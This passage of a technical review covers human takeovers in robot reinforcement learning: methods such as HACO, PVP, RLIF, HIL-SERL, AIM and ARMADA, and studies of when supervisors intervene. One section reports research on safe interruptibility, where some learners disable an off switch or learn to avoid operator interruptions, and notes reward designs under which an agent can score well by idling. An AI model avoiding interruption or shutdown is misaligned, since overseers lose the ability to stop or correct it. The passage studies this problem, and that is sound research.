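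Both versions had a success rate of zero. Each result comes from one training run, but the behaviour is so extreme that chance is unlikely to explain it.

The 83% is less certain, because Peng and colleagues, who include all three of HACO's developers, later measured at most 35.5% in MetaDrive when they compared HACO with PVP. HACO's agents also drove too cautiously, going slowly and often giving way at junctions. Li and colleagues attributed this to the corrections, since people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. The intervention cost may also have contributed, because a slow car gives people fewer reasons to step in, but Li and colleagues' experiments don't separate the two causes.

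### Which learners ignore interruptions

HACO's intervention cost has to be strong enough to cancel the agent's incentive to seek takeovers, but weak enough that the car doesn't learn to stop. A learner that ignored takeovers would not need this balance. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* which learners have this property.

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, an operator has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot loses its reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* when its policy, despite repeated interruptions, approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever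 interrupted it again.

They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, another TD algorithm, does not. Q-learning updates a value using the best action available in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the action the machine actually carried out there, even if a person imposed it.

Suppose a robot arm can take a short route or a long one. The short route passes a vase, where the operator takes over nine times out of ten and makes the arm back away. At the vase, carrying on is worth 0.9 and the operator's detour is worth 0.5. The long route is worth 0.7 from the start, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value of setting off on the short route depends on the update:

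| Next action used in the update | Value of the short route | Route the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ | Short |
| The executed action | $0.9 \times (0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5) \approx 0.49$ | Long |

If the update uses the action the agent chose, the agent behaves as if the operator weren't there. If the update uses the executed action instead, the agent learns to avoid the place where the operator steps in. But it can also learn to seek takeovers if the operator handles a difficult spot much better than the policy can at that stage of training, because the operator's skill raises the value of going there.

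The operator must sometimes let the arm pass, or the agent will never learn the value of carrying on. Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore requires the probability of interruption to start below 1 and approach it only gradually. They also found that a simple change fixes Sarsa: whenever the operator interrupts the agent, the update draws the next action from the agent's own policy. They left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without action values, can be made safe as easily.

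### Overrides as modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any situation in which the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a rule, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, to the usual description of a task. The rule gives the probability of executing action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. It can represent a human takeover, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

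They compared four learning objectives, which all lead to the same behaviour when nothing modifies the actions:

- *Reward maximisation* looks for the policy that earns the most reward in total, whatever happens at individual steps. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and keep what works, pursue this objective. They find the best policy for a world that contains the overrides, so they have an incentive to avoid any override that lowers the reward.
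- *Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning and updates towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The rule $P_A$ appears nowhere in this expression, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides.
- *Virtual policy value* updates towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the agent's own policy. It has the same solution and ignores overrides too.
- *Empirical policy value* uses the same expression, but $a'$ is the executed action. The agent takes account of overrides at later steps but not at the current one. It therefore has an incentive to steer away from situations where overrides would cost it reward. Some tasks have no solution under this objective.

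Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa converge to these solutions whenever a solution exists, provided the agent keeps a separate value for each state-action pair and tries every pair infinitely often. They then tested the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

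| Objective | Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | No |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual policy value | Sarsa with the agent's own next action | No | Yes |
| Empirical policy value | Sarsa with the executed next action | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as a designer would want in both worlds. A learner that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its own controls, because it sees both as modified actions.

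The designer can sometimes choose between these outcomes by deciding what to log. If the log stores the executed action, Q-learning ignores the modification. If it stores the action the policy intended, along with the state that followed, Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment and takes it into account. For takeovers, the log should therefore store the person's action as the one that led to the next state.

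Sarsa ignores overrides when its update uses the agent's own next action, even though this version is on-policy, meaning that it learns only about the policy it is following. This contradicts a common explanation among earlier researchers, who suspected that off-policy learners ignore overrides and on-policy learners respond to them.

### What this implies for HIL-SERL, RLIF and PVP

The conclusions in this section are derivations from the published update rules, and the researchers who developed these methods did not test them.

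HIL-SERL's critic updates towards

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

with the next action drawn from the robot's own policy, and the log stores the person's action when the person is in control. The reward depends only on whether the task is complete. HIL-SERL therefore pursues the virtual policy value, apart from a bonus for varied actions, and has no built-in incentive to seek or avoid the operator. In the can episode, the value of step 25 depends on what the policy itself would do at step 26. If the policy would keep pushing against the door, the person's rescue doesn't make the mistake look better. Once the policy has learned to back away, the state is worth more because the robot can now recover by itself.

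This is exactly true only under the conditions of the proof, which a neural network trained for two hours doesn't meet. If an operator always prevents a certain action, the critic has no data on its consequences, so its estimate of that action's value is a guess. Luo and colleagues also saw overestimated values after long, successful takeovers, which shows that human data can distort HIL-SERL's critic even though the update has the right form.

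RLIF uses the same underlying algorithm, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its reward depends on takeovers. In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues define the reward as 1 for every step without an intervention and 0 otherwise, which leads to the same policy as the −1 penalty they use in practice. This reward is meant to make the agent avoid takeovers, but it rises whenever there are fewer of them, even if the supervisor was just distracted. An arm that hovered over the table for all 40 steps without prompting a takeover would get the best possible score. The supervisor therefore has to treat doing nothing as a mistake too, and HACO's stationary car suggests that this problem can arise in practice.

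PVP and HACO also fall outside the theorem. Both update towards the agent's own next action, yet HACO without its cost on takeovers still drove towards the edge of the road. This happened because the proxy values come from takeovers, so they are high where people step in and then spread to earlier steps. Li and colleagues similarly attribute it to the proxy values describing the agent and the person driving together rather than the agent alone. PVP has no such cost and relies on its −1 labels to make the agent's bad actions unattractive.

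### When a falling takeover rate is good news

Researchers often plot the takeover rate during training and present its fall as a sign of progress. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at a share $m$ of the steps it controls, and the person takes over after a proportion $d$ of mistakes and a proportion $f$ of acceptable steps. The rate at which takeovers begin is then

$$md + (1-m)f$$

If 20% of steps are mistakes, with $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$, the takeover rate is 19.6%. Halving the mistakes lowers it to 10.8%. A graph of takeovers would show the same drop if the agent didn't improve but a tired supervisor began to miss just over half of its mistakes.

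A falling takeover rate is therefore good evidence that the agent is improving when the person's standards and attention stay the same and the situations stay equally hard. Simulated supervisors keep the same standards and attention. In RLIF's pen-turning task, the supervisor followed one fixed rule throughout, and the takeover rate fell as the success rate rose. But the supervisor was designed to raise some false alarms, so even a perfect agent could not have brought the rate to zero.

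Real supervisors often change their behaviour on purpose. HIL-SERL's operators step in often at first and then hold back, so part of the decline in interventions comes from the instructions. Li and colleagues asked people to take over from HACO less often, but for longer each time, and success fell from 83% to 40%. Those takeovers were infrequent because of the instructions, so their frequency didn't measure how well the agent drove.

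Comparing methods by their takeover rates is also risky. In Peng and colleagues' keyboard experiments, the person controlled 48% of the training steps with HACO and 79% with IWR, but IWR's policy succeeded more than three times as often in tests. In CARLA, removing PVP's equal sampling cut both the number of human steps and the success rate by more than half. These figures come from single runs and cover the whole of training, but they show that an agent that needs less help doesn't always drive well.

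The takeover rate is the weakest measure for RLIF and HACO, which train the agent to reduce takeovers. A low rate then shows that the agent has achieved its training objective, which may differ from the task. Testing the policy without a supervisor is a better check, and the researchers behind all these methods did this. On a real road, however, such a test would remove the protection that takeovers provide.

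### After the person hands back control

A low takeover rate can also hide damage that appears only after the person hands back control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extended the modified-action model to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Its simulated drone had to cross an area with ten other moving aircraft, using patchy traffic data and only occasional information about its destination, so its policy relied on a memory of earlier observations. This memory kept updating during an override, while somebody else was steering.

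Conrad and colleagues flew each mission twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. With a standard policy, 15% of these pairs had a collision after the override that did not happen in the uninterrupted flight. They excluded flights that crashed during the override or within 15 steps of its end, so these collisions were not just caused by a supervisor handing back control at the last moment. In 23% of pairs, the override turned a successful mission into a failure.

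To separate the effect of the memory from that of the change in position, they copied the memory from an interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted one. This alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Clearing the memory at the end of the override made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

To address this, Conrad and colleagues tell the policy whether somebody replaced its last action and what action it had proposed. They built three networks that use this information in different ways. The best results were 74% fewer collisions after an override and 69% fewer lost missions. In a small test with one human operator and 40 flights per network, an override spoiled about 65% of missions with the standard policy and 21% to 25% with the new ones. All the experiments used simplified simulations, and Conrad and colleagues call for more training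 runs and more human trials.

The length of each override also mattered. A single override of 20 steps spoiled 48% of missions, while four overrides of five steps each spoiled about 30%, even though the supervisor controlled 20 steps in both cases. Measuring only the share of steps under human control would miss this difference.

Conrad and colleagues did not examine whether the drone learned to seek or avoid overrides, but their training method suggests that it did not, because overrides came at random times and the drone could not make them more or less likely. The policy update skips the steps that the supervisor flew, because their rewards belong to actions the policy didn't choose. The critic still learns from those steps, so the policy's earlier actions can get credit or blame for what the supervisor did next. If a pilot stepped in whenever another aircraft came close, the drone could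 influence when it was overridden, and so could learn to seek or avoid overrides. Conrad and colleagues used overrides of this kind only to test policies that had already finished training.

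## Letting the machine decide when to ask for help

In PVP, HIL-SERL and the other methods that let a person take over whenever they choose, someone must watch every training step, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. In robot-gated training, software sets the gate $g_t$ instead. Wan and colleagues say the software must call the person early enough to prevent a failure but not so often that it wastes human effort. The software also needs a rule for returning control to the robot.

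### Asking when the policy is unsure

The early rules relied on uncertainty. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained a group of networks on the same task and let the robot act only if the networks' average action was close to the expert's and their outputs agreed with one another, both within fixed limits. Otherwise, the robot carried out the expert's action. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains, the expert still had to supply an action at every step, so EnsembleDAgger made training safer without saving the expert time.

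ThriftyDAgger did free it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined the test for disagreement with an estimate of the risk of failure:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_{\text{success}}(s,a)$$

Here $Q_{\text{success}}$ estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task, discounted for the time it will take. The risk test catches familiar situations in which the robot often fails, such as a ring wedged against the side of a peg. The user chooses a budget, for example calls for help at 1% of steps, and the software sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores so far.

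In 2021, ten people used ThriftyDAgger to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, which required people to watch all three robots and left no time for the game. But a budget for help requests doesn't limit how long the person stays in control each time. In a test with one robot and a 1% budget, the person performed about 42% of the steps in successful training episodes, compared with 17% under HG-DAgger.

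These thresholds also adapt poorly as the policy improves. EnsembleDAgger's are fixed, and ThriftyDAgger's percentiles always mark some states as the worst 1%, however good the robot has become. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tested ThriftyDAgger against its own method, AIM, by training a simulated car on a road with traffic cones and a roadblock. ThriftyDAgger requested help almost continuously along the straight stretch for the first 2,000 steps, and was still requesting it near the obstacles after 4,000, when AIM had stopped.

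In later tests on a real arm, reported in *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) found that ThriftyDAgger often interrupted successful attempts, particularly in the early rounds, before the policy had improved much. These results suggest a more basic problem, which is that an unsure policy isn't necessarily about to fail. Their alternative ignores the policy and uses a general-purpose network to estimate progress from camera images. It calls the person when estimated progress drops sharply or stops rising. With the same settings throughout, it produced the best or joint-best final policy on three of four real tasks, with 20 test attempts each. But it can only call for help after a failure has begun to develop, which Li and colleagues say limits its use in high-risk settings. Its two checks need 75 and 225 steps of history, so the 40-step episode in the can task would end before either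 could raise an alarm.

### AIM: predicting when a person would step in

AIM, short for Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, appeared in June 2025. It uses PVP's kind of value labels with the signs reversed, so that a high value means a person would probably take over. An expert watches the first two episodes and takes over at will. A critic $Q^I$ then trains on the expert's steps:

$$J^{\text{AIM}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h}\left[(Q^I(s,a^h)+1)^2 + f\,(Q^I(s,a^\pi)-1)^2\right]$$

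The factor $f$ is 1 if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, and 0 otherwise. AIM samples $a^\pi$ from the current policy each time, so once the policy has learned to act like the expert in some state, $f$ becomes 0 and the +1 label disappears.

A TD term with no reward spreads these values to other states, as in PVP. In the can episode, steps 16 to 25 again tend to get high values, but here a high value is a warning instead of approval. In a later attempt, the robot could ask for help at step 16, before the arm reaches the door.

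Two rules then control the gate:

- The robot asks for help when $Q^I(s,a^\pi) > \beta$, where $\beta$ is the 95th percentile of $Q^I$ over the states in the robot's own data. The software keeps recalculating it.
- The robot takes over again when its proposed action is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. The software sets $\epsilon$ to the average squared distance between the two across the expert's data.

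The critic only decides when to ask. The policy itself learns by behaviour cloning on the expert's actions.

Cai and colleagues expect requests to become rarer as the values fall. But $\beta$ falls too, and about 5% of the states in the robot's data always lie above it. Requests can still decline if the robot no longer gets into the bad situations in its older data, as may have happened on the road with the cones.

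In the main MetaDrive experiment, a trained network acted as the expert, and each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. When the expert could take over at will, every training step counted toward this limit because the expert had to watch. For robot-gated methods, only the steps that the expert drove counted.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Expert's steps | All training steps | Success |
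|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Software | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Software | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Software | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert succeeded in 84% of attempts. AIM clearly beat the other two robot-gated methods with about the same amount of expert driving. Its lead over PVP depends on counting a step of watching the same as a step of driving. AIM's expert drove nearly five times as many steps as PVP's, and AIM's car practised almost four times as long. In a grid world, AIM reached 63% with 400 expert steps, ThriftyDAgger 42% with 2,000 and PVP 34% with 200. Removing the TD term cut AIM's MetaDrive success to 57%, so spreading warnings to earlier states evidently matters.

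The network used in place of real people responded at once and drove nearly as well as the task allowed, whereas a person called away from other work needs time to understand the situation. AIM also assumes that people step in when they would have acted differently, but the supervisors whom Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded tended to step in when progress stalled.

### ARMADA: several robots per operator

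If a robot can call for help, one operator can look after several. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a system for this in October 2025. Its failure detector, FLOAT, works in four steps:

1. It converts the camera images into the features that the policy itself uses.
2. It matches the attempt so far against every recorded demonstration using *optimal transport*, a method for finding the cheapest way to pair up two sequences.
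3. It takes the cost of the closest match as a failure score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen percentile of the scores from successful attempts.

The alarm joins a queue, and the next free operator takes over that robot. Some failures can't be corrected by then, such as a fallen mug or marbles spilled across the table. ARMADA therefore *rewinds* the robot to the latest moment when its score was at most a fifth of the current one, while a person puts the objects back. If the score were 0.50 with the can jammed against the door, the arm would return to the last step with a score of 0.10 or less, perhaps step 15. The operator could then demonstrate the rest of the task from a normal starting point.

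Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius, which needs constant supervision, on four real tasks. Over three rounds, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9 points on average, more than four times Sirius's gain. However, rewinding made ARMADA need more intervention than Sirius in the first round, so its intervention rate had more room to fall. Rewinding also improved the training data, and the gains were noticeably smaller without it. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of letting the robot ask for help.

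When three robots folded towels at once, the system collected more than twice as much human correction data as one robot did in the same time. But several robots can need help at once. If each of three robots independently needs help 10% of the time, at least two will need it together about 3% of the time. With ten robots, that rises to 26%, and one operator would often have to leave a robot waiting.

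FLOAT averaged nearly 95% accuracy across the four tasks, but it was less reliable in a further comparison on hanging a mug, where it caught 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful attempts. It can flag a slow but successful grasp as a failure and detect a subtle early error late. Because it uses the policy's own visual features, it may also miss some errors of perception, such as an incorrect estimate of how a mug is turned.

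### UniIntervene++: automatic corrections with a human backstop

ARMADA still needs a person for every correction. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) also automates many of the corrections. When the estimated chance of success stops rising, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier attempt. On five real tasks, people controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL. But UniIntervene learns its trigger and recovery policy beforehand and keeps them fixed, so they can become outdated as the robot improves.

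In October 2026, the same group made the intervention rule learn alongside the policy. The system that Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, describe has a *scheduler* that chooses between three controllers:

- the policy that the robot is learning;
- *trajectory correction*, which steers the gripper back to a point on a successful demonstration;
- *CodePolicy*, a task-specific program that combines simple movements and gripper commands using the estimated positions of objects.

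The chosen controller runs for $k$ steps, and the scheduler then receives

$$R = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} - c_{\text{help}} - c_{\text{time}}\min\left(\frac{k}{K},1\right)$$

The first term is the task reward. The penalty $c_{\text{help}}$ applies only to the two automatic helpers, and $c_{\text{time}}$ discourages long turns, with $K$ setting the scale. The scheduler learns an action value for each controller and normally picks the controller with the highest value. If the policy can finish the task as well as CodePolicy can, using the policy yields a higher reward because it avoids the help penalty. The scheduler can therefore return control to the policy the same way it hands control to a helper, without a separate rule.

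If CodePolicy always takes over, the policy gets no practice and the scheduler cannot detect when the policy has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore makes the policy run unaided at regular intervals. It lengthens these trials after the robot keeps up with the demonstrated path in several of them, and shortens them if the robot strays too far or somebody has to stop it.

The helpers' steps train the policy the same way human corrections do in HIL-SERL. The results below are averages over five real tasks, with 60 test attempts each. Another system, AutoSERL, also automates corrections, using a single demonstration.

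| Method | Success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The last figure measures who corrected the robot, not how much correction it needed. Human and automatic help together covered 56.04% of UniIntervene++'s training steps, slightly more than the human share with HIL-SERL. The policy did take more control as training went on. In a ring-moving task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

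Much of the improvement came from CodePolicy, a program that could already do much of the task. Without it, success fell to zero on both tasks that Lin and colleagues used to test the parts separately. Learning when to intervene may also have helped, but it mattered less. The learned scheduler succeeded in 88% and 85% of attempts, compared with 75% and 80% when controllers were chosen at random with fixed probabilities. The difference on the second task is three attempts out of 60.

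The human share also depends heavily on the experiment. For wiping a whiteboard with HIL-SERL, the same group reported 30.5% in June and 63.1% in October. A person also has to watch the robot and be ready to override it, mostly early in training when the policy may do something unsafe. Lin and colleagues don't report how long this supervision lasts.

### What people still have to do

| System | Work left for people |
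|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | Supply an action at every step; choose both thresholds |
| ThriftyDAgger | Record demonstrations; set a budget; respond to calls |
| AIM | Watch the first two episodes; respond to calls with good actions |
| ARMADA | Record 50 demonstrations per task; rescue robots and put objects back; judge which attempts succeeded |
| UniIntervene++ | Record demonstrations; provide the task program and a success signal; stay ready to override |

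Letting the robot ask for help also changes what a takeover means. A requested takeover shows only that a detector raised an alarm, whereas one that a person initiates shows that they objected to the agent's behaviour. If RLIF trained on requested takeovers, each false alarm would penalise good behaviour. PVP would treat the absence of a takeover as approval even when nobody was watching. AIM and ARMADA avoid these problems by learning the task from the corrections, and UniIntervene++ avoids them by using a task reward.

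Requests for help can benefit real supervisors. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked images for another task. A learned alert system sent 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 for fixed rules about speed and progress. With the learned system, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rules, and people rated their workload at 39 out of 100, versus 44 with the fixed rules and 52 with no alerts. However, only 63% of the learned alerts led to an intervention followed by progress. People can ignore an alert or respond late, and the robot took about 11 seconds on average to return to useful exploration after an alert.

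A car in traffic can't wait as long for help as an exploring robot can. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that a driver usually has only a few seconds to take the wheel after a request, and may crash otherwise. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 110 metres in four seconds. A *silent failure*, in which the car makes no request at all, is worse, and *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) discusses displays that help drivers deal with such failures. No threshold removes the problem, because a detector that misses one failure in five gives the driver no warning in those cases. On a public road, requests can therefore only supplement the attentive driver that Kelly and colleagues relied on. They can replace constant watching where the robot can stop safely and a missed failure does little more than spoil an attempt.

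## When people really take over, and how the methods then rank

Sirius assumes that people take over about two seconds after a mistake, RLIF assumes that they take over after a bad action, and PVP assumes that they approve of any action they don't intervene on. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked assumptions like these against recordings of real supervisors, then based Q-OIL on what they found.

### Eight people and a robot that was still learning

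Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. This produced 24 training runs, roughly 2,000 attempts and about 200,000 steps. The participants watched two camera views, one of the whole workspace and one of the gripper, and took over with a 3D mouse. For each task, the gripper always started in the same place and the goal didn't move.

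A log of takeovers doesn't reveal how well the robot was doing at each step. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its critic as a yardstick. The only reward was for success, so a state's value under a good policy depends on how far away success is:

$$V^*(s) \approx \gamma^{d(s)}$$

where $d(s)$ is the number of steps still needed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 20 steps from success is worth about 0.82, and one 40 steps away is worth about 0.67.

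People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps, as measured by $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$. This was true of all eight participants. They did not seem to be reacting to individual bad actions, because the ratio of the value of the robot's action to the value of the best action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other steps.

On this account, the supervisor in the can episode takes over at step 26 because the can has got no closer to the shelf for ten steps, not because of any single movement. RLIF would then penalise an action that may be no worse than the nine before it.

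The set-up may have encouraged participants to wait before intervening. The paper describes them as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the result partly reflects that instruction. Waiting also did little harm, because nothing in the simulator could break. A driver whose car turns towards a pedestrian, by contrast, has good reason to react to a single action.

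### How good the corrections were

The same critic can grade the person. If an action leads to success in $n$ steps, its value is roughly $\gamma^n$, so taking a logarithm recovers $n$. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each human action by the ratio

$$\frac{n(s,a^h)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

where $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. If the best action leaves ten steps to go and the person's leaves 15, the score is 1.5. Corrections averaged 3.16 and ordinary demonstrations 1.91. The reference policy scores 1 by definition.

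Each score covers one action and assumes that the reference policy acts from the next step on, so the figure of 3.16 doesn't mean that people took three times as long to finish. One clumsy movement rarely triples the remaining time unless the robot has almost finished or drops something, so states close to the goal probably contribute a lot to the average. Small errors in the critic also affect the score most in those states. A value of 0.95 corresponds to about five remaining steps and a value of 0.90 to about ten, so an error of 0.05 can double the score. The gap between corrections and demonstrations is more informative than either number alone, because the same critic scored both.

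A second measure covers the whole takeover. For a takeover of $k$ steps starting at $s_t$,

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{k}\log_\gamma \frac{V^*(s_t)}{V^*(s_{t+k})}$$

A takeover's score is the number of steps by which the robot got closer to success, divided by the number of steps the person used. Suppose the reference policy would need 12 more steps to succeed from step 26 of the can episode, and 7 more after the person's eight-step rescue. The score is then $(12 - 7)/8 \approx 0.63$. A score of 1 means that the person was as quick as the reference policy. In the recordings, 83.0% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning that they left the robot further from success.

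Some of these losses may reflect a different plan rather than a lack of skill. After training, the robot's final policy often favoured different actions from those the person had chosen in the same states, although both succeeded in about 70% to 80% of attempts. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the person and the policy had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. If the critic has learned only one route, a person who moves the gripper round to the other side will appear to make things worse.

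The third comparison matters most for PVP and PPL, which treat the person's action as better than the rejected one at every step of a takeover. The critic gave the person's action the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. By that measure, about 30% to 48% of the labels are wrong. The true share may be lower, because two actions in the same state often differ little in value, and noise in the critic then pushes the result towards 50%. Even so, this result makes it look much less safe to assume that a clumsy correction still gives a true label.

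### Predicting when a person will step in

Researchers who want to test a method thousands of times need a program that takes over as a person would. RLIF's supervisor compares the value of the agent's current action with that of its own. *MILE*, short for Model-based Intervention Learning (2025), adds what the person expects the robot to do. In its model, people must decide before they see the robot's next action, so they rely on a mental model of the robot, $\hat\pi$. If the person would take action $a^h$, the probability of a takeover is

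$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a^h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a^h) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\left[Q(s,a')\right] - c\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. This is a *probit model*. Suppose a robot is moving fast towards a glass jar. The person's own action is worth 2 more than what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ is 1. The probability that they take over is $\Phi(2 - 1) \approx 0.84$. If the jar is plastic and the difference is 0.5, the probability falls to $\Phi(0.5 - 1) \approx 0.31$.

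MILE also uses this model for training. It assumes that people choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, so differences in value equal differences in the logarithms of those probabilities:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s)$$

The formula then needs no critic. MILE puts the robot's policy in place of $\pi_h$ and trains it together with a second network for the mental model. Half of the loss rewards correct predictions of when the person steps in, and the other half is behaviour cloning on the corrections. Steps without a takeover therefore also train the policy, as evidence that the robot's expected behaviour wasn't much worse than the person's. In the can episode, steps 16 to 25 would wrongly count as such evidence, because the model uses only the current state. The MILE paper acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a person who waits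 for the robot to fail in a recoverable way.

In a study with ten people and a real robot arm that pushed a block through a matching hole, MILE predicted takeovers better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicted no takeover. People were in control about 30% to 40% of the time.

Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the current state with recent history. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in value over the last $k$ steps, their progress-based rule is

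$$P(\text{takeover at step } t) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{when } \Delta_t < \delta \\ \beta & \text{when } \Delta_t \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. They tried every window $k$ from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds $\delta$ from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept a single setting for all people and tasks. The best window was nine steps and the best threshold was −0.158.

Because the threshold is negative, standing still doesn't trigger the higher probability. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm 20 steps from success would have to slip back to about 41 steps from success within nine steps to trigger it. Teegavarapu and colleagues' plots show takeovers after both plateaus and drops, but the single threshold that best predicted takeovers detects setbacks, such as a dropped object, more readily than stalls.

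They then tested the rule on human data that they had kept out of the fitting:

| Model of timing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Based on the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Based on progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

*Precision* is the share of predicted takeovers that really happened, and *recall* is the share of real takeovers that the model predicted. The random model's scores imply that people took over at about 84 of every 1,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the progress model would predict about 290 takeovers, of which only 51 would be right, and it would miss 33 real ones. That is still clearly better than the action-based model. The test didn't include MILE's probit model, so nobody has compared it with the progress model on the same recordings.

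### The same person, the same video, a different moment

Takeovers are hard to predict partly because people aren't consistent with themselves. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second. For the less consistent one, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A rule that depends only on what the robot does can't predict such takeovers exactly, because the robot did the same thing each time.

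This inconsistency is a problem for Sirius, which discards a fixed two seconds before every takeover. If the delay varies by three seconds, that window will sometimes miss the mistake entirely and sometimes remove good behaviour.

Experience also affects when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. The study is a useful check because it was not designed to promote a learning algorithm. The robot's movements were recordings, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. Each person could intervene once in each of four scenarios by giving the robot a new waypoint.

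The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who waited until the robot was closer to the point where it got stuck. Many participants mentioned the robot stalling or returning to ground it had already covered, which supports the idea that people watch progress. One intermediate operator waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. Only the intermediate and experienced operators' interventions significantly increased the area the robot went on to explore. In one scenario, the robot did better without help.

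The statistical tests treat each person's four scenarios as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The study also had only five experts. But if novices do step in before the robot has had a chance to recover, RLIF would penalise behaviour that might have turned out well, and EIL and Sirius would mark or discard good steps.

One way to avoid the timing problem is to locate the start of the mistake from the robot's progress. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. After each rescued attempt, their method, PACT, searches back from the takeover for the point where estimated progress began to drop. It then lowers the critic's targets from that point until progress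 recovers or the person steps in. In the can episode, PACT could in principle pick out steps 16 to 25 whether the person reacted after one second or four. On five real tasks, PACT averaged an 82.5% success rate with people controlling 32.3% of the steps, while HIL-SERL averaged 58.0% with people controlling 47.1%.

### Six methods with real supervisors

After measuring how people behave, Teegavarapu and colleagues tested which methods could learn from them. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, lifting a block and moving a can. There were 48 training runs, so each person trained each method once per task. Each run lasted 8,000 steps for the block and 12,000 for the can.

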